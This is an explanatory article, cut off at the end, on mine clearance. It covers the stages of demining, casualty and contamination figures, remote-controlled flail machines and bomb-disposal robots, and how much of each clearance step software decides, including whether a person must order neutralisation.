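# Remote-controlled and autonomous mine-clearing robots, and the human order to neutralise

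## How mines and other explosive devices are found and cleared

Mine clearance, or demining, means finding the mines, bombs and unexploded munitions that a war leaves in the ground or water and making them harmless. Armies do it to get through minefields, while civilian organisations do it so that people can farm, build and walk on the land again. For most of its history, people did this work with metal detectors and hand tools, close enough to the explosives that a mistake could kill them. Remote-controlled vehicles, camera drones and software that detects mines in sensor images have since taken over parts of the work.

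Clearance teams look for explosive devices, a term that covers land mines, sea mines, unexploded munitions and improvised bombs. Different kinds are set off by different things, which determines how close a person or machine can safely get.

### The kinds of device

An anti-personnel mine is small and lies on the surface or just under it. A footstep or a pull on a tripwire sets it off. An anti-vehicle mine is much larger and usually needs the weight of a car or a tractor to set it off. Some types instead go off when a vehicle pushes over a rod, or in response to the magnetic field of a large mass of metal passing above. A person can often walk across a pressure-operated anti-vehicle mine unharmed, but deminers don't rely on this, because age can change how a mine behaves and soldiers sometimes lay anti-personnel mines around anti-vehicle mines to keep clearance teams away.

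Unexploded munitions are shells, rockets, bombs and submunitions (the bomblets that a cluster munition scatters) that were fired or dropped but failed to explode. They were not designed for a victim to set off, so their behaviour is hard to predict. Any one of them may lie inert forever or explode when a child picks it up.

Improvised bombs need not look alike, and the maker chooses the trigger, which can be a pressure plate, a tripwire, a timer, a radio signal or a wire operated by a person. Bombs that the victim sets off work as mines, and statisticians count them as improvised mines. They killed or injured 1,530 people in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

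Sea mines drift, float on a mooring cable or lie on the seabed. The oldest designs explode when a hull strikes them. Influence mines respond to a ship's magnetism, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes, and some explode only after several ships have passed. Clearance at sea follows the same steps as on land, but sonar mostly replaces the metal detector.

### The five steps, on a farm track

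Clearance has five stages: reconnaissance, detection, identification, neutralisation and verification. An invented but ordinary case illustrates each stage. Soldiers held a village for two months and left. A farmer wants to use the track to his fields again, but an anti-vehicle mine with a plastic body lies under one of the wheel ruts. A team of eight will clear the track by hand. The times given here are rough, and thick scrub or scrap metal can make the work take several times longer.

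**Reconnaissance** means surveying an area to establish where devices may lie and which ground people have already searched. It begins with a non-technical survey, during which nobody sets foot on the track. Surveyors question the farmer and his neighbours, look for military records and aerial pictures, and note the wreck of a tractor near the second bend. In the technical survey that follows, a team enters the ground with detectors to narrow the boundary. After two or three days, the surveyors have marked off 200 metres of track, five metres wide. They are in little danger as long as they keep to ground they know to be safe. But any device they leave outside the boundary may injure someone later, because nobody will search there.

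**Detection** is the step in which a sensor signals that there may be a device at a given spot. A deminer in a visor and a protective apron works up a lane about a metre wide, looks for tripwires, cuts back the grass, sweeps the detector over a narrow strip and then moves forward to the next. A plastic mine holds very little metal, so the detector has to be so sensitive that it also reacts to nails, cartridge cases and bits of fence. Signals like these, where there is no device, are false alarms. Detection takes up most of the time, and the danger is that the deminer will kneel on a device the detector has missed.

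People in the trade commonly quote a manual clearance rate of 10 to 50 square metres per person per day, with the low end for overgrown or metal-littered ground. At that rate, the 1,000-square-metre farm track would take one person 20 to 100 days, or the team of eight two and a half to twelve and a half working days. The team would spend nearly all of that time on ground with no explosive devices in it.

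**Identification** means establishing what the object is, down to the type of device where possible. The deminer loosens the soil by hand until part of the object shows. This takes from a few minutes to an hour for each signal, and most signals turn out to come from rubbish. It is probably the worst moment of the job, because the deminer's hands and face are close to an unidentified object, and whoever laid it may have added a second device to harm anyone who moves it. When plastic casing appears, the deminer stops, marks the place and calls the supervisor, who recognises the type from its shape and markings.

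**Neutralisation** means destroying, disabling or removing the device so that it can't do harm. On an empty farm track, the supervisor will probably choose to have the team explode the mine where it lies, usually with a charge set beside it. This takes an hour or two, most of it spent moving people out of range and posting sentries on the approaches. One person is in danger for the few minutes they spend next to the mine. The supervisor checks that everyone is clear and gives the order to fire.

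In manual clearance, people find the device, examine it and give the order to destroy it, so there is a human decision between finding and destroying without anyone having to design that safeguard. The people who find a device and those who destroy it may belong to different organisations. *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), Mine Action Review's assessment of national clearance programmes, reports that several international organisations in Ukraine were still waiting in September 2024 for accreditation to dispose of explosive devices. A team without this accreditation can find a mine but must leave its destruction to someone else.

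**Verification** is the check that the ground is clear. The deminers search the crater for remains of the device and for a second one, finish the lane, and hand over to an inspector, who rechecks a sample of the track. A day or so is enough for a site this small. If the inspector finds a device the team missed, the team repeats the work. Otherwise, the farmer gets a document confirming the clearance and can drive to his fields.

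### Four settings, four tolerances of risk

The farm track is an example of humanitarian clearance, which means clearing land for civilian use to a stated depth and standard, with no known device left. Families will use that land for decades, and children will dig in places where no soldier would have walked. The tolerance for missed devices is therefore close to zero, though it cannot be zero because detectors have limits and the ground below the stated depth is not searched. Deminers have weeks to clear a field and years to clear a district, so one who is unsure can stop and come back in the morning.

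In breaching, engineers open a lane through a minefield so that troops can pass, often under enemy fire. Armies lay minefields largely to hold attackers in place under that fire, so the engineers have minutes, or at best hours, to open the lane. Their commander accepts that some mines will remain in it and that one may destroy a vehicle and kill its crew. The engineers mostly skip identifying individual objects and instead use ploughs, rollers and explosive line charges on the whole strip of ground.

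Route clearance keeps a road open for convoys, patrols and supply lorries. The team has only hours to clear a stretch of road and its verges, and must return regularly because someone can lay a new device overnight. Commanders want to keep the risk low, but they accept some because failing to get the lorries through also has consequences. Where improvised bombs are the main threat, a long halt over a suspicious object can be dangerous because the person who laid a bomb may be watching the team, ready to detonate it.

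Bomb disposal begins with a single object that somebody has already found, such as a Second World War aerial bomb on a building site or a bag in a railway station. Hardly any searching remains beyond a check for a second device, so the team mainly works on identifying and neutralising the object. The police may have a day to evacuate the neighbourhood around an old bomb, but only minutes if a device has a timer. The team stays until the object poses practically no risk. To achieve this, the operator may accept broken windows or a wrecked car, and a degree of personal danger that no bystander should face.

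A pause of one minute before neutralisation costs next to nothing on the farm track. In a breach under fire it can cost lives.

### How much there is to clear

Land mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, ten per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. The figure comes from *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), in which the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group summarises the annual count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) gave 6,279 casualties for 2024, with 1,945 people killed, 4,325 injured and nine whose fate was unknown. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, splits the 2025 total into at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured, so almost all of the recorded increase was in injuries. All these figures are minimums, because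 researchers can only count the cases they learn about.

About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891, followed by Syria, with 1,602, where the number rose by more than half as people went home after the fall of the Assad government. Humanitarian clearance exists to prevent situations like Syria's, where the fighting is largely over but families have returned before the deminers have finished.

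Deminers worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). That is about one mine for every 1,400 square metres. The average is crude because it mixes dense rows of mines with empty fields, and because machines did part of the work. At that density, a person clearing 25 square metres a day would search for about eleven working weeks to find one mine. The time a supervisor needs to decide on its destruction is negligible by comparison.

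Ukraine is the largest case and has the most confusing numbers. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) page *Ukraine* gives more than 139,000 square kilometres of suspected land as of mid-2025, about a quarter of the country. Handicap International's *Landmine use in Ukraine* (2026) gives about 132,076 square kilometres at risk in February 2026, with another 41,924 already back in safe use. Those two figures add up to 174,000, the number in the title of Русецька's Radio Svoboda article *174 тисячі квадратних кілометрів небезпеки*. The highest figure in circulation therefore appears to include land that people are using again.

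Mine Action Review's figures are smaller by orders of magnitude because they cover only surveyed land where explosive devices are suspected or confirmed. At the end of 2024, the authorities had listed 105,877 square kilometres for a first survey because troops or fighting had been there. Mine Action Review reports that the authorities suspected or had confirmed anti-personnel mines on 76.72 square kilometres of surveyed land. Its *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) reports that, a year later, 539.51 square kilometres of surveyed land might hold leftover submunitions. A little over half of that area was confirmed to hold explosive devices of some kind, and the rest was suspected.

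The time needed for clearance depends heavily on which area is used. Ukraine's military cleared 1,347 hectares (13.47 square kilometres) in September 2026, according to *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026). At that pace, the 539.51 square kilometres would take a little over three years to clear and the 132,076 about eight centuries. Neither is a forecast, because the smaller area leaves out hazardous land with no sign of submunitions and all unsurveyed land, while the larger is mostly ground where a survey will probably find nothing. Norwegian People's Aid, one of the clearance organisations in the country, classed less than five per cent of the land it had surveyed as suspected or confirmed hazardous.

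Reconnaissance is therefore very valuable. Mine Action Review found that in 2025 non-technical survey alone released 98.39 square kilometres of Ukrainian land that the authorities had listed as contaminated with submunitions. Official records show that deminers cleared 41.40 square kilometres of such land that year and found no submunitions on 38.40 of them. Better information beforehand might have spared them much of that work.

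Clearance teams cannot reach some of the ground. Ukraine bars non-governmental teams from working within 20 kilometres of the front, and operators have been verbally advised to stay 30 kilometres back because attack drones have made the shorter distance unsafe. Most of the explosive devices lie in the front-line zone, which is roughly 1,200 kilometres long and five kilometres deep. Teams sometimes have to clear the same land again because new attacks scatter more munitions over it.

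The case for machines is that searching by hand is slow and dangerous for the deminer. Two questions remain open. The first is which of the five steps a machine can do, and how reliably. The second is whether a person must still give an execution order, an explicit command without which the machine cannot neutralise a device it has found.

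## Remote operation, in which a person drives the machine

A person drives most of the clearance machines in use today from a distance, controlling their movements continuously. Engineers call this remote operation or teleoperation. The machines make no decisions about explosive devices. The operator still has to find the way, judge what lies in front of the tool and choose when to act, but does so from a place where an explosion should do no harm.

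Control runs in a loop. A camera on the machine sends a picture to the operator's screen. The operator decides what to do and moves a joystick, which sends a command back to the machine to turn its tracks or bend its arm. A new picture then shows the operator whether the movement had the intended effect.

In a crewed armoured machine, the driver goes through much the same loop from a seat inside. The driver can look out directly, feels the ground through the floor and needs no radio link, but has only the armour as protection from a blast. Engineers can convert a crewed machine into a remote-controlled one. Ukraine's Khartiia unit did this with an M113, a tracked troop carrier, for use on mined ground, according to 24tv.ua's *Замість сапера до вибухівки піде гуманоїд Roger*. The British company Pearson Engineering and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) converted a Warrior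 infantry fighting vehicle and gave it a mine plough, according to Shephard Media's *The path to a safer future*, an article that Pearson sponsored.

A machine on a programmed path differs from a remotely driven one because someone has chosen its movements beforehand and nobody steers while it carries them out. Many jobs combine programmed movement with remote control. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 people who regularly operate remote arms in nuclear plants, operating theatres, the deep sea and bomb disposal. The nuclear operators were happy to let an arm follow a stored and double-checked path through empty space, but they wanted to take back control before it touched anything.

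### Range, jamming and bandwidth

A radio signal weakens with distance, and hills, walls and earth block it. Makers therefore usually quote control distances for open ground with a clear line of sight between the antennas. A robot that drives round the corner of a building can lose its link at a fraction of that distance. Relay radios help, as does a fibre-optic cable that the robot trails behind it. Two of the three bomb-disposal operators whom Louca and colleagues interviewed noticed no delay over fibre, and the operators preferred it for that reason, even though the cable can snag.

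The link also has to carry enough data. Video takes up far more than joystick commands, so on a poor link the operator gets coarser pictures or fewer of them. A picture that refreshes five times a second can be 200 milliseconds out of date before any transmission delay. The problem is far worse under water, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and operators without a cable often have to send their signals as sound. An operator of underwater robots in the same interviews reported delays of up to a minute over such a link, which allowed only safety checks and general instructions.

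Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that a radio link uses. An enemy may jam the control link to stop the machine. Bomb-disposal teams also use jamming to block radio triggers, and then have to keep their own robot's frequency free.

The closest measurements come from *TEAR* (2026), which simulated a failing network while people handled an object by remote control. It varied the delay and the share of data packets lost separately. Delay mostly made successful attempts slower. Moderate packet loss had little effect, but severe loss made more attempts fail and could leave the robot acting on old or incomplete commands. A jammer may cut off all data at once, so the simulation probably shows a milder problem than jamming would cause. Designers normally make a machine stop when its link fails, which is safe for bystanders but may mean that somebody has to retrieve it from a minefield.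 The loss of the link is one argument for letting machines do more on their own.

### Depth and touch

Many bomb-disposal robots have relied on single-lens cameras, which give a flat picture. The operator has to judge distance from shadows and relative size, or by nudging the object with the gripper, which may set off a bomb.

A stereoscopic display restores some of the lost depth by giving each eye its own picture. *Effectiveness of Stereoscopic Displays for Indirect-Vision Driving and Robot Teleoperation* describes an experiment with simulated driving and a real robot, in which people finished faster and steered more accurately with a stereoscopic display than with a flat one. Illing, Westhoven and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Immersive Teleoperation Systems using Standardized Tasks and Measurements*, later compared a laptop showing several flat camera views with two stereoscopic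 systems, one of them an ordinary virtual-reality headset. The stereoscopic systems were significantly faster only for manoeuvring, and they caused simulator sickness, a kind of motion sickness.

Headsets did better in *PUPPET* (2026), where 30 people with technical backgrounds practised a task and then repeated it. They needed 69 seconds with a headset, 95 seconds with a flat screen and 72 seconds in person. The overall difference in completion time was only just statistically significant, and the participants were not handling explosives. The case for headsets is therefore reasonable for moving a robot around but weaker for fine work on an object. Professionals also disagree about headsets. Two of the four nuclear operators in the interviews rejected them outright, while none of the bomb-disposal operators did.

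Touch is harder to replace. One nuclear operator gave the example of screwing on a nut by hand, where a person feels at once that the thread has crossed. Some remote arms pass such forces back to the operator's hand, which engineers call haptic feedback. The bomb-disposal operators in the interviews work without it and have to rely on sight to tell what their gripper is doing.

### Half a second of delay

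Delay here means the time the machine and its link add between an event in front of the camera and the machine's response to the operator's command. Video processing, command smoothing and slow motors add to the delay caused by the radio, and *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) concludes that speeding up a single part brings only a limited improvement.

If the delay is half a second, a heavy machine working the ground at 1.5 kilometres an hour moves about 0.2 metres in that time, and a small robot driving towards its target at 7 kilometres an hour moves about a metre. The operator also takes time to react. *ExtremControl* (2026), a study of a remotely controlled humanoid, gives about 200 milliseconds as typical, which raises the distances to roughly 0.3 and 1.4 metres. Braking adds further distance.

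A distance of 0.3 metres matters little for a mine-clearing machine that is metres wide. But if a robot approaching a suspicious bag stops 1.4 metres too late, it drives into the bag.

Operators slow down when communication with the robot is delayed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick. They tested six delays, from zero to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, average speed fell and the robot strayed further from the route. Comparing each delay with the next, the researchers found the first statistically significant drop in both speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

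The volunteers also wore caps that recorded their brain activity. Signals that usually accompany mental effort changed as the delay rose from 100 to 200 milliseconds, so the drivers were apparently working harder before their driving got measurably worse. Between 400 and 500 milliseconds, neither the brain signals nor the speed changed significantly, and the researchers suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay. These thresholds are rough because the study tested only ten people, whose average age was 23. A tired operator in the third hour of a job might well reach them sooner.

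When an operator controls a robot arm, the effect of delay depends on whether the object moves. In *ExtremControl*, adding delay to a humanoid's controls reduced the share of ping-pong balls it returned from 80 to 20 per cent, while stacking cubes only took longer, 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6. Delay also makes tasks that involve contact harder. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators fitted a sample into a slot by remote control, and a round-trip delay of two seconds cut their success rate from 90 to 65 per cent because they felt the contact forces too late. The researchers did not consider 65 per cent acceptable.

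A suspicious object mostly lies still, so a bomb-disposal operator usually doesn't need to react quickly. One operator described a common exception to Louca and colleagues, which was opening the door of a parked car. Gripping the handle is easy, but once the door starts to swing, the grip can slip, and the operator has less than a second to correct it. This operator's radio link had a delay of up to one or two seconds, so the robot lost its grip before the screen showed it slipping. The team solved the problem by taping a crowbar to the robot and hooking the door open.

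*High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* brings together two laboratory findings on whether people can get used to delay. Richard Held and colleagues found that at delays as small as 0.3 seconds people no longer experience the machine's movements as their own, and that practice hardly changes this. William Ferrell found that people still cope by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and then making the next one, so the time needed rises in proportion to the delay.

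Both findings fit what professionals report. A fault left one underwater operator in the interviews working with a two-second delay, but after some practice the crew could still replace components and connect plugs. Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, who studied robots that copy the operator's arm movements, also found that users quickly develop coping strategies. So delay rarely makes a job impossible when the object stays still and nobody is in a hurry. Under fire, or beside a device with a timer, moving and waiting may take too long.

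In a 2017 NC State study of 22 people, those who were better at noticing small changes in time also coped better with the lag, which might help in choosing operators.

Engineers have tried to reduce the effect of delay by giving the operator immediate touch cues. Du, Vann and colleagues (2024) tested this on 41 people in *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays*. Real-time touch cues shortened the task and reduced frustration, even though the picture lagged behind. The method is hard to apply to bomb disposal because a cue that arrives before the real signal has to come from a simulation, and nobody has a reliable model of a bomb built by a stranger.

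No matter how good the link is, each machine needs one operator's full attention. An operator who looks away while the machine moves is no longer controlling it, so a second robot needs a second operator. Remote operation takes people out of danger, but whether it also saves labour depends on how much ground the machine covers while one person drives it.

### Heavy machines that work the ground

The heavy machines look like tractors or bulldozers without a cab. They carry either a flail, which is a shaft with spinning chains that beat the ground, or a tiller, which is a toothed drum that churns it. Both tools set off mines or break them up.

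According to Antipov's *Современные роботы-сапёры*, Russia's Uran-6 is a tracked machine of about six tonnes with interchangeable tools, and its operator drives it using cameras on the hull. Russian accounts commonly give its control range as up to about a kilometre.

The Croatian company DOK-ING builds the much heavier MV-10, which weighs 22 tonnes and carries a flail and a tiller, one behind the other. In *BSDA 2026* (Petrov, 2026), DOK-ING's demining specialist Krešimir Marjanović gives a control range of 1.5 kilometres. Ukraine has received 69 of the machines, the first in 2024. Marjanović said that all of them still worked in May 2026, including one the Ukrainians had repaired after a drone strike, and that MV-10s had survived nearby explosions of large anti-vehicle mines. He works for the maker, but he also trained the Ukrainian operators on site. He gave Petrov no figure for how much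 ground the machine clears.

Pearson Engineering has sold earlier versions of its MineWolf 370 to customers in the Middle East, and Ukraine's armed forces also use the machine. The company claims that the new 2026 version can be controlled from up to three kilometres away and can clear up to 4,500 square metres an hour and 30,000 square metres a day. At the top hourly rate, the machine would reach the daily figure in less than seven hours. Pearson says it can run for twelve, which leaves time for slower ground and pauses.

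If the claim holds, one MineWolf covers as much ground in a day as 600 to 3,000 deminers searching by hand at the usual rates, and it could work through the farmer's track in about a quarter of an hour. The comparison favours the machine, however, because a deminer's daily figure is for ground searched and found clear, while Pearson's is for ground the tool has passed over. The company's figures do not show how many mines remain in that ground.

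An operator one and a half or three kilometres away is well clear of a mine blast but can still be hit by other weapons. Attack drones in Ukraine have many times that range. Marjanović said that the MV-10s worked inside the combat zone but behind the immediate front line.

The operator of a machine like this chooses a strip of ground and sends the tool through it. The mines in that strip explode or break apart without the operator having seen them or made a decision about any particular one. By contrast, someone who steers a robot's arm towards a suspicious bag sees one object and chooses what to do to it. A person fully controls the movements in both cases, but a separate order is given only for the bag, after somebody has found it.

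### Small robots with an arm

The small robots descend from a machine that Peter Miller, a British military engineer, based on the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow in 1972. It could approach a bomb in place of a soldier, and the army called it Wheelbarrow. According to Antipov, engineers later replaced the wheels with tracks and added equipment for inspecting and handling objects.

The layout has hardly changed in fifty years. PackBot, introduced by the American company iRobot in the early 2000s and now made by Teledyne FLIR, is a tracked robot with a folding arm. Extra track sections on its sides help it climb stairs, and the operator drives it from a tablet. QinetiQ's TALON dates from the same years and has reached its sixth generation, with better cameras, arms and electronics on the same kind of tracked body. Makers tend to quote control distances of several hundred metres to about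 a kilometre in the open for robots of this size. Clearance rates in square metres per hour don't apply to them, since they deal with one object at a time.

A tracked robot with a single arm can lift a good deal but isn't precise. *FC-EODR*, which describes a two-armed alternative, attributes this to the joint gears, which have a lot of play, so the gripper's real position can differ from the one the operator expects. Operators need long training to allow for this, and handling a device takes longer.

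Training also matters because it teaches operators how the system works and where its limits lie. All three bomb-disposal operators whom Louca and colleagues interviewed said that an operator must have this knowledge, and no other requirement scored as high with them. Across all four professions, the experts put it ahead of new technical features.

### When the robot cannot finish

A robot may fail to finish for ordinary reasons, such as a door it can't open or a low battery. Sometimes the job needs two hands, one to hold the object steady and one to work on it. The team may try another tool or send a second robot. If that fails and the device can't stay where it is, a technician puts on a heavy protective suit and walks up to it.

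When a robot can't deal with a device, a technician in a protective suit has to approach it on foot, which bomb-disposal teams call the long walk. By then, the robot's cameras have usually shown the technician what the object looks like and perhaps how to approach it. But the technician still ends up within arm's reach of the device, where the suit gives limited protection. Dominic Asquith, a former member of the British special forces, told 24tv.ua that every operator in the trade knows the walk.

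Asquith works for Minerva Humanoids, an American start-up that presented a two-armed humanoid robot called Roger in 2026. The operator wears a headset, sees through cameras in Roger's head and moves Roger's hands by moving their own. Balance, walking and getting up after a fall are autonomous functions, meaning that software determines the movements, while the hands remain under remote operation.

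In Minerva's example, Roger would walk up to a suspicious drone on the ground, set down a portable jammer, set up X-ray equipment, take an image, and then carry the drone to a protective container. Technicians do this with ordinary tools made for human hands, and the company wants Roger to use the same ones. Stairs, door handles and car interiors are also built for the human body, which is the main argument for giving the robot a human shape.

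L3Harris, an American defence company, mounted two arms on its large tracked T7 robot and showed it to operators from the British Ministry of Defence. One arm is for lifting and the other for delicate work such as unzipping a backpack. The company claims that its hand controller reduces both the operator's workload and the time for a task by 20 per cent, citing a study with the US Army Research Laboratory and further data of its own. That claim doesn't show what the second arm adds.

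British government scientists are working towards the same goal with other machines. *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation*, a UK Ministry of Defence announcement, describes a four-day trial in which robots climbed stairs and opened doors autonomously, and a robot dog neutralised a test bomb. The ministry says it wants robots to do more tasks remotely, so that fewer operators have to approach a device. The announcement has no figures on how often the robots failed, or on how many times they might have saved an operator from approaching a device.

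A humanoid robot can fall over next to the device it was sent to examine, a risk that tracked robots largely avoid. Software that helps the robot get up again does not help if the fall sets off the device. The delay problem also remains, because hands that copy an operator's movements can respond only as quickly as the communications link allows.

Minerva has shown Roger to specialists at NATO's bomb-disposal centre in Slovakia and planned its first paid trials for autumn 2026. The company says Roger weighs less than 100 kilograms and fits on a car's passenger seat, but it has not published the robot's speed, battery life, payload or precision. Without these figures, especially precision, outsiders cannot judge how many long walks Roger would save.

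## Autonomy, or which steps the machine decides for itself

Remote operation takes one person's full attention for each machine. Developers try to reduce that demand by giving part of the operator's work to software, and they often then call the whole robot autonomous. That label is too broad for mine clearance, where software may do one task while people do all the others. For example, a robot may be able to navigate a field by itself but be unable to tell a mine from a tin can.

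It is more useful to assess autonomy for each function than for the robot as a whole. A function is autonomous if the machine decides on and carries out that step without a person's command at that moment. "Decides" only means that software selects an action from sensor data, using rules people wrote or a model people trained.

Developers can add such functions one at a time. In April 2026, US Army researchers demonstrated a package of sensors and AI-enabled software for detecting explosive hazards, which they had fitted to a variety of ground vehicles and robots (Lafontaine, 2026, *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection*). The package changes how a vehicle's crew detects devices, but the same person can keep driving.

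### Seven functions

Clearance involves seven functions that software could take over: moving, covering the area, detecting, identifying, choosing a method, triggering neutralisation and verifying.

Moving means getting from one point to another without hitting anything or tipping over. When the machine decides how to move, a person gives it at most a destination, and the software picks the path, the speed and the way round any obstacle. Mistakes usually cause delays or the loss of a robot, although on mined ground a wrong turn can also set off a device.

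Covering the area means passing the sensor over all of the ground. A machine that handles this step itself plans its own strips, records where the sensor has been and goes back to fill any gaps. Ukraine's NEO-1 robot searches a strip 1.3 metres wide, 24tv.ua reports. Four such strips would cover the farmer's five-metre track with only 20 centimetres to spare, so a robot that strayed by a hand's width could leave a sliver unsearched.

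A machine decides on detection when its software, rather than a deminer listening to the signal, determines whether the signal may come from a device. This can happen without anyone calling the machine autonomous. NEO-1's software suppresses signals from small pieces of metal such as shell fragments and wire, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has 460,000 hectares of mined land*. The operator may judge every signal that remains, but the software has already ruled out the others.

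Identifying a mine requires more autonomy, because software has to replace the supervisor who recognised the mine on the farm track. The next step, choosing how to neutralise the device, depends on the surroundings as well as the device itself, since an explosion that is harmless on an empty track may bring down the wall of a house. If a machine has only one tool, its designer has largely made this choice in advance.

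Triggering neutralisation is the irreversible step. The machine decides this step if its software fires the charge, or starts another process that will destroy or disable the device, without a person's command at that moment. An execution order would reserve the step for a person.

The last step is verification, in which the software classifies the device as gone or a whole strip of ground as clear. If it is wrong, nobody may notice until someone walks there.

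### How far a person is involved

People can keep more or less control over each function. The usual scale has four points, and the firing of a charge on the farm track illustrates the differences:

- A person commands each action. The supervisor decides to fire and sends the command, which the machine carries out.
- A person approves. The software proposes to fire and waits until the supervisor agrees.
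- A person can veto. The software announces that it will fire in, say, one minute, and does so unless the supervisor stops it.
- No person is involved. The software fires the charge and at most records that it has done so.

Engineers often describe the human as "in the loop" for the first two points, "on the loop" for the veto and "out of the loop" for the last.

Moving from approval to veto reverses what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor is looking at another screen or a jammer has cut the link, a machine that needs approval leaves the charge unfired, whereas one subject only to a veto fires it, perhaps while a deminer is walking back to fetch a tool. An automatic stop on losing the link doesn't help if the link is working but the supervisor isn't watching.

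A robot's autonomy also depends on how much each command covers. In September 2026 the US Army announced the winners of a contest for humanoid robots. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) describes how one of the robots, Alex, walked through a field on spoken commands, then through woods and over gravel while a person steered it by remote control. A person was in command both times, but an instruction to walk across a field leaves the software much more to work out than a joystick does, so "a person commands each action" can describe quite different amounts of autonomy.

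Since the scale applies to individual functions, one machine can have several levels of autonomy. Minerva Humanoids (2026) describes Roger as using software for balance and navigation while a specialist commands every critical action. In its account of the British bomb-disposal trial, the UK Ministry of Defence said the robots opened doors "autonomously" but did not state who commanded them to fire disruptors, tools that break a bomb apart.

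A machine's level of autonomy can also change during a job. SIGNAL Media reports on a group of American, Italian and Ukrainian researchers whose mine-detecting robots are "progressively autonomous", but an operator in Ukraine can take control of one in Pennsylvania.

An overall autonomy grade for the robot would hide what matters most for safety, which is whether a person decides to fire. Most people would call a robot highly autonomous if software handled six of the functions, even if it couldn't destroy anything without a person's order. A vehicle that a soldier steers by joystick looks remote-controlled, but if its detector is wired directly to a weapon, no person decides whether to fire.

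### Four systems, function by function

Of the four systems compared here, only NEO-1 is known to have an army's approval for service. Ukraine's defence ministry announced the approval on 9 June 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys NEO-1 Ground Robot for Remote Demining and Frontline Logistics*. The robot weighs about 60 kilograms, runs for up to eight hours and has a control range of 500 metres, or three kilometres with extra equipment. It automatically adjusts its metal detector to the soil and sends live video to the operator.

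Hubina (2026), in *Ukraine approves NEO-1 bomb disposal robot capable of detecting mines and grenades*, reports that the ministry describes NEO-1 as a system for remotely detecting explosive devices. This description is narrower than the title's "bomb disposal robot", and the equipment that Euromaidan Press and 24tv.ua list is for searching and carrying loads. NEO-1 has an automatic and a manual mode, but it's unclear what the automatic mode covers. It might steer the robot along a set line, or only run the detector.

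In November 2026, the American company Skylark Labs had a two-legged robot search with an ordinary hand-held metal detector. Antipov, who links to a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense, writes that a person supervised the robot. That could mean approving each step or standing by with a stop button. The Army contest gives some reason for caution about what a humanoid can do unaided. The humanoid Alex tried to shovel earth into a bucket, failed, and later collapsed and was carried away on a stretcher. Robert Griffin, a researcher on the team behind Alex, told Military Times that each of the Army's requirements went beyond the state of the art.

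Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and the start-up Molten Labs had a much more ambitious plan for a swarm of vehicles the size of golf carts that would detect mines, burn them out with a torch and scoop up the remains (Donnellan, 2020). A small group of specialists would stay 100 metres from the nearest vehicle. Paul Cronin of Molten Labs expected the system to work ten times as fast as a human deminer and for four times as long each day, making it 40 times as productive. In June 2020, however, the team was still refining navigation and ground marking and had not yet developed the mine sensor, so his estimate relied on an assumed detection speed.

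In July 2016, the makers of the Mine Kafon drone said that it could autonomously map, detect and detonate land mines. *This drone can detect and detonate land mines* (Perlongo, 2016) reports their view that the technology could rid the world of mines in less than ten years.

| | NEO-1 | Skylark Labs humanoid | CSIRO swarm | Mine Kafon drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | Approval for service, 2026 | Demonstration, 2026 | Plan, 2020 | Makers' claim, 2016 |
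| Moving | Automatic and manual modes, scope of the automatic mode not stated | Under supervision, who steered not stated | Vehicle plans its path and avoids obstacles | Implied by the claim of autonomous mapping |
| Covering the area | 1.3-metre strip, who plans the strips not stated | Not stated | Vehicle follows lanes that it has painted itself | Autonomous, by the makers' claim |
| Detecting | Software filters out small debris, who judges the rest not stated | Hand-held metal detector, who judged the signals not stated | Autonomous in the plan, sensor not yet developed | Autonomous, by the makers' claim |
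| Identifying | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Choosing a method | Not stated | Not stated | Several tools in the plan, who picks one not stated | Not stated |
| Triggering neutralisation | Not stated, no tool for it mentioned | Not stated, no tool for it mentioned | Torch in the plan, need for a person's approval not stated | Autonomous, by the makers' claim |
| Verifying | Not stated | Not stated | Vehicle paints "all safe" lines, any check after burning not stated | Not stated |
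| Source | Euromaidan Press, 24tv.ua | Antipov | Donnellan | Perlongo |

The evidence is weaker for the more ambitious systems. The robot approved by an army only searches for mines, as far as anyone has described it, while the two systems meant to destroy mines had only been planned or promised.

None of the four machines identifies what it detects. This matters little for NEO-1, because a person can examine whatever it finds. A machine that destroys what it detects without identifying it has to treat every signal as a mine, so the Australian torch would have spent much of its time burning scrap on ground full of nails and cartridge cases.

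Mine Kafon's makers hoped to rid the world of landmines within ten years, a period that ended in July 2026. Casualties had risen the year before, so that hope plainly failed. It is unclear whether the drone ever cleared mined land. The Australian team hoped to have its machines in real minefields by about 2022, but it is also unclear whether its swarm ever did more than paint lanes.

### Robots that mark and robots that wait

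Some machines are hard to classify even when their makers describe them well, such as a robot that drives itself but leaves every device in place.

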